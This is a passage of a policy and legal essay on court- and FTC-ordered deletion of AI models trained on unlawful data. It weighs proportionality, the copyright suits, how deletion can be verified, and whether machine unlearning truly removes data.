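As Kaminski explains Lee's argument, deletion for unlawful data is meant to undo a wrongful gain, so it depends on how the company got its training data. Deletion for harmful use is closer to a product recall. It is meant to remove something dangerous from the market, and it requires no proof that the company did anything wrong, only what Lee calls "a pattern of hazardous defect". She describes the two as "distinct remedies that happen to share the same mechanics". The EU's AI Act already lets authorities order the recall or withdrawal of AI systems.

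This distinction matters for proportion because the Shakespeare calculation doesn't apply to a recall. A face recognition model trained entirely on lawful photos can still lead shop staff to accuse innocent customers. Whether a recall is proportionate depends on how much harm the model does and whether the company can fix it. Recalls usually escalate from a warning label or a small repair to refunds and an end to production, and Lee thinks this range balances safety against the benefits of a useful product. Hutson and Winters want both to "break" harmful models and to take away the gains from unlawful data. On Lee's argument, they seem to need a separate justification for each.

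She also objects that deletion can miss the wrongdoer. One company may collect the data, another train a general model on it and a third adapt the model for a product. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025) find that these AI supply chains lack the modularity that would make failures easy to isolate and correct. If the FTC orders the third company to delete its model, the company that collected the data unlawfully may lose nothing. If it orders the second to delete the general model, it could also break the products of many other customers who did nothing wrong. Lee accepts that this may be justified when the offence is egregious or the potential harm is great, but thinks it often will not be.

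Supporters can reply that the risk to customers is useful. A company that could lose its product because of someone else's data has a reason to ask where the data came from and to insist on a contract that compensates it if the answer is false. This probably works better for a large buyer than for a small firm that must accept a developer's standard terms. Kaminski notes that the FTC also required Rite Aid to instruct third parties that had received its data to delete any models they had trained on it. That approach deals with companies that received the data, but not with an original wrongdoer that supplied it.

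### The copyright suits

Copyright owners may be the first to make a judge decide whether deletion is proportionate, because they have a statute that mentions destruction and defendants that are willing to fight. Section 503(b) of the Copyright Act, which the *New York Times* relies on, plausibly covers a trained model that can output its training data nearly word for word. But Wilf-Townsend explains that before ordering destruction, courts apply the usual test for a permanent injunction. They ask whether the plaintiff has suffered an irreparable injury, whether money would be inadequate, which side would suffer greater hardship and what the public interest requires. A "no bad bytes" rule would therefore conflict with how courts already use the copyright statute.

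In 2025, Wilf-Townsend knew of no court ruling on model deletion. Prominent American rulings since then have dealt with the earlier question of whether training on copyrighted works is fair use, meaning a use the law allows without the owner's permission.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training was fair use but building a library of pirated works was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported. Under the wording of an FTC order, a company that obtained its data unlawfully would lose any model it had trained on that data. But on Alsup's reasoning, a company can obtain works unlawfully and still train on them lawfully. The owners of the works would then have a good argument for destroying the library but a much weaker one for destroying the model.

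In September 2026 the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on the question. It upheld a decision that Ross Intelligence had infringed Thomson Reuters's copyright by using material derived from its Westlaw headnotes, which summarise points of law, to build a legal search tool, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Wilf-Townsend's test might well support deleting a specialised tool like this, built from a competitor's work, if the headnotes supplied most of its value. But Ross is defunct, and the court stressed that the case was not about generative AI, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports.

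The *New York Times* suit against OpenAI would be a much larger test. Almost three years after the newspaper sued, the court had still not issued a summary judgment ruling on fair use, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. The US government has sided with OpenAI. If the court finds that training was fair use, the request to destroy the models will lose most of its basis.

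Wilf-Townsend has become more cautious about calling deletion disproportionate in this case. In the abstract of *Ordering Model Deletion* (2024), he gave it as an example of a suit where deletion was likely to be "disproportionate and contrary to law". In his 2025 article, he says that deletion might be justified if OpenAI infringed copyright in huge portions of its training data.

A rough calculation suggests how his test might apply. Rijo reports that the publishers in the litigation assert rights in 10.8 million works. If each had 1,000 words, which is only a guess, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 on all of them, they would come to about 14 billion tokens, or 0.11% of the reported total. That share is about 12,000 times Shakespeare's, and edited journalism is probably worth more per word than the average web page, but the publishers' works are still unlikely to account for most of the model's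 value.

The other parts of the test also seem to favour OpenAI. The company knew it had no permission, but the law is unsettled and the government supports its position, so a judge may hesitate to treat it as a knowing lawbreaker. The news publishers are also asking for damages for each article, so the court would have a remedy other than deletion.

The case for destruction would be strongest if evidence showed that the models still reproduce articles and that OpenAI cannot prevent it. Even then, the court would have to find out where the copying happens. The Wikimedia Foundation, in a brief that supports neither side, argues that training the models was probably fair use but that ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers probably was not. A judge who agreed could order OpenAI to stop that practice and leave the models intact.

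## Whether deletion can be carried out and checked

A company can erase a model's files in minutes, but finding every model that an order covers and proving that none remains are harder. In their 2022 draft, Hutson and Winters concede that they have "more questions than answers" about how companies would do this.

Companies retrain models on new data and build new versions from old ones, so someone may have to work out years later which records went into which version. Many companies also buy a finished model and adapt it, and Hutson and Winters expect some of them to read an order too narrowly, even in good faith. Others may claim their records are trade secrets. The regulator has to identify the affected models, make sure the company destroys them, and penalise it if it does not.

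So far the FTC has relied mainly on sworn statements to confirm deletion. Kurbo also had to keep records of its compliance for ten years. Hutson and Winters object that this takes "massive trust" in an industry known for misleading claims about its products. Kogan's unreliable assurance to Facebook in the Cambridge Analytica case gives their objection some support. A statement under penalty of perjury is a stronger safeguard than a private assurance, but it doesn't help when an honest executive doesn't know which models used the data.

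Hutson and Winters want orders to name at least the models or products the agency already knows are affected. They also want independent, government-funded bodies with the power to trace what an order covers and confirm that it has been deleted. Under their proposal, a company could not use being "too big to disgorge" or having poor records as an excuse.

Naming the models in the order would leave less room for argument, but the agency has to know about them before writing it. An independent inspector could ease the secrecy problem by examining a company's records in confidence. The draft does not explain how such a body would work, and even a good inspector would struggle if the company had never recorded what data it trained on.

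### One order and three models

Suppose a travel company buys a general language model from a developer. It fine-tunes the model on two million customer chats that it had promised to delete, and uses the adapted version to answer customers. A year later, it has the adapted version write 500,000 sample answers and trains a smaller, cheaper model on them. The FTC then orders the company to destroy any model "developed in whole or in part using" the chats, the wording it used for Everalbum's biometric data.

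The order does not cover the model the company bought, because the developer trained it without the chats. If the company had also sent the chats to the developer, a later model from that developer might fit the order's description. But the order binds the travel company, so the FTC would probably need a separate case to make the developer delete anything.

The adapted version is clearly covered, even if the chats changed very little in it. The company may still argue that it bought the model and did not "develop" it, the kind of narrow reading Hutson and Winters fear. Complying might not be hard. Companies often fine-tune a model by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights alone. If this company did that, it could delete the add-on and train another on lawful data. If it changed the weights themselves, it would have to delete that copy but could start again from the model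 it bought.

The smaller model is the difficult case because the company trained it only on the sample answers. The company would say that it did not use the chats to develop this model. The FTC would reply that the company used them indirectly, since the sample answers reflect what the adapted version learned from the chats. The Cambridge Analytica order would help the FTC more here, because it covers work product that "originated, in whole or in part," from the data. The company's position would also be weak if the sample answers repeated customers' names or travel plans, since the company would then have trained the smaller model directly on some of the unlawful data.

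In *Forget Me Not?*, Hutson and colleagues want orders to cover descendants of a deleted model and require companies to list them. They cite Everalbum as a precedent, but that order reached no further than the models trained on the photos. An agency that wants an order to cover later models should say so and set a limit, because the phrase "in part" could otherwise cover every later model trained on any of the company's published answers.

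To follow such an order, the travel company would need to know what data each model was trained on, which model it started from and whether it was trained on another model's outputs. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, recommends recording where training data came from, where it is stored and what it is used for. With those records, an inspector could trace the chats to the adapted version, but not necessarily to the smaller model.

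### Keeping a model without the unlawful data

If a company can remove the effect of the unlawful data, it may not need to lose everything else the model learned. Achille, Kearns and colleagues (2024), in *AI model disgorgement*, classify five ways to remove that effect. The four researchers, all then affiliated with Amazon Web Services, use "disgorgement" to mean removing the data's effects while keeping the model as useful as possible, which is closer to a developer's aim than to an enforcer's.

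| Method | When the company must act | What it offers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the data | After training | Certain removal | Expensive for large models |
| Machine unlearning | After training | Probable removal | Hard to measure what remains |
| Separate compartments | Before training | Certain removal | Lower accuracy, and little saving if the data is scattered |
| Differential privacy | During training | A limit on the effect of any small part of the data | Weak for large groups of records |
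| Synthetic data | Before training | A model that never processes the original data | Much lower accuracy in an early test |

The simplest method is retraining, in which the company destroys the old model and trains a new one on lawful data. This fits the FTC's existing orders. If the company saved a copy of the model from before the unlawful data came in, it can restart from there. However, Achille and colleagues warn that a retrained model may behave differently enough to disrupt products that rely on it.

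Dividing training data into compartments makes retraining cheaper. Suppose a company splits its data into 20 equal parts, trains a separate model on each and averages their answers. If all the unlawful records are in one part, the company retrains only that model, at about 5% of the original cost. It could also drop that model and use the other 19. Achille and colleagues report image classification experiments in which compartments cut the cost to as little as 0.3% of full retraining, with some loss of accuracy.

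Most of this saving disappears if the unlawful records are scattered. If the company assigns *n* of them to the 20 parts at random, the expected number of parts that contain at least one is 20 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ):

- 1 record affects 1 part.
- 10 records affect about 8 parts.
- 100 records affect 19.9 parts, so the company has to retrain almost everything.

Keeping each source of data in its own part avoids this, but the company then has to know where its data came from. Achille and colleagues add that a model trained on a single kind of data tends to be biased, and that combining many such models can give poor results.

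The company also has to choose compartments before it starts training. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that nobody can add them afterwards to a model such as Meta's Llama 3 405B. A company that does plan ahead might still have to destroy the whole combined model under the FTC's usual wording, because it developed that model "in part" with the unlawful data. An order could avoid this by requiring the company to destroy only the affected parts.

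Differential privacy adds random noise during training so that the model comes out almost the same with or without any small part of the data. The guarantee weakens as that part grows, so differential privacy is a poor defence for a company that unlawfully collected data from millions of people.

A company using synthetic data creates an artificial dataset that resembles the original and trains on that instead. Achille and colleagues tried this with photographs of flowers. A model trained on the artificial pictures identified 52% of the flowers correctly, compared with 96% for one trained on the originals. Better methods might close this gap, but if the originals were unlawful, the new model would still be in much the same legal position as the travel company's smaller model.

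### What unlearning does and does not remove

Machine unlearning is attractive because a company can apply it to a finished model with little computation. Many methods estimate what the weights would have been without certain data and adjust them to match. This can be exact for simple statistical models, but it is an approximation for large neural networks. Hutson and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich, who reported making a language model "forget" the Harry Potter books in about one hour on a single graphics processor. Training the model had taken 184,000 processor-hours.

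Bogen and colleagues argue that "unlearning" has come to mean either removing the influence of training data or stopping a model from producing certain outputs. Most methods for generative AI do the second. If a law requires a company to remove data, suppressing the outputs is unlikely to be enough, because the information may still be in the weights.

Removing data does not guarantee that a model's outputs will change. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because he appears in people's personal photographs. Removing someone's medical records would not stop a model from inferring their health from other people's data. Both removal and suppression can also damage abilities they were not meant to affect.

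Some of these objections matter less for model deletion than they seem to. Bogen and colleagues accept that if the wrong was using someone's data without consent, removing that data may be enough, even if the model can still make inferences about the person. Most of the FTC's orders concern how companies obtained or used data, so retraining without the data would usually resolve the complaint. The company would still have to find all the relevant data, and Bogen and colleagues ask whether that should include, for example, photographs that show the person only in the background.

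Recent experiments give a stronger reason to distrust the cheaper methods. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a test of 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model, after attempts to make them unlearn hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. The researchers briefly retrained each version and measured how much its accuracy on multiple-choice questions improved. Versions treated with two of the methods regained about 27 and 30 percentage points. Some others regained little, but only because unlearning had ruined their general abilities. A regulator who measured only the regained knowledge could mistake this damage for successful removal.

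Further training might just teach a model the material again. This is a problem for the test in *BLADE* (2026), in which researchers retrained models on the same data the models were supposed to have forgotten. Both leading methods did worse afterwards, but a model that had never seen the data would also have learned something from it. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) sets out a better design, in which the retraining data is related to the forgotten material but excludes the test questions and answers.

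*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that a small number of forgotten or closely related examples fully restored the lost knowledge, while unrelated examples did not. Training on biology also brought back knowledge of cybersecurity. Biology texts teach very little about hacking, so that knowledge was probably still in the weights rather than newly learned.

Compressing a model can also undo unlearning, without further training. Companies often round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, rounding to one decimal place gives 0.5 in both cases, and the change is lost. According to *FIT to Forget* (2026), rounding weights to four bits can restore much of the unlearned information. A company could undo unlearning this way by accident during ordinary engineering.

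Newer methods resist some of these attacks. In *RepSelect* (2026), researchers compressed an unlearned model and, in separate tests, retrained it on 282 documents, either general biology texts or unrelated material. None of these attacks raised the probability the model gave to the correct answers by more than 0.1 points. Fine-tuning on a dataset chosen for relearning was at least as strong an attack as these.

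These experiments used fairly small models, and most tested knowledge of a subject rather than particular people's records. They show that a model's failure to answer questions is weak evidence that the data is gone, though they do not rule out a reliable method in future. A company under a deletion order already has the weights and may well have similar data that it collected lawfully, whereas the outside attacker researchers usually imagine has to get hold of both.

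Unlearning can expose the people it is meant to protect. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) sets out tests for such leaks, including attacks that compare a model before and after unlearning, which can reveal whose data the company removed. Destroying the old version reduces this risk, but an inspector may need that version to check what the company did.

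### Deletion as the fallback

Hutson and colleagues accept that unlearning "rarely matches the completeness of full model deletion", but they still see a use for it in settlements. A company would have to remove the unlawful data from its model as far as feasible and, "if infeasible, then delete the model". Unlike Ring's order, this proposal does not excuse a company that cannot remove the data by the deadline, so companies would have a reason to keep good records and to build models from which they can remove data.

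Hutson and colleagues suggest that companies log how they retrained a model so that an outside assessor can repeat the process and check the result. With some compartment methods, the same deletion should produce the same weights each time. Repeating the process is a much better check than asking the model questions, but it confirms only that the company followed the procedure. If the company left half the unlawful records off its deletion list, the assessor could reproduce the retraining exactly and still miss them.

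Hutson and Winters also say that orders should not treat output filters as deletion. They are more lenient toward approximate unlearning and would let settlements name methods such as brief fine-tuning or adding noise to the weights, as long as the company also tests the results and filters the outputs. They acknowledge that these methods can leave traces, and the 2026 experiments suggest that the traces can be large.

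Hutson's later position therefore narrows the case for full deletion without abandoning it. The 2022 draft treats destroying the model as the normal consequence of building it on unlawful data. The 2026 article reserves deletion for cases where unlawful data runs through the whole model or the company cannot separate it from the rest. The change is sensible if "feasible" removal means retraining the whole model or the affected compartments. If it also includes approximate unlearning, a company could pass a few tests and keep most of what it gained from the data, which is what Hutson and Winters set out to prevent.
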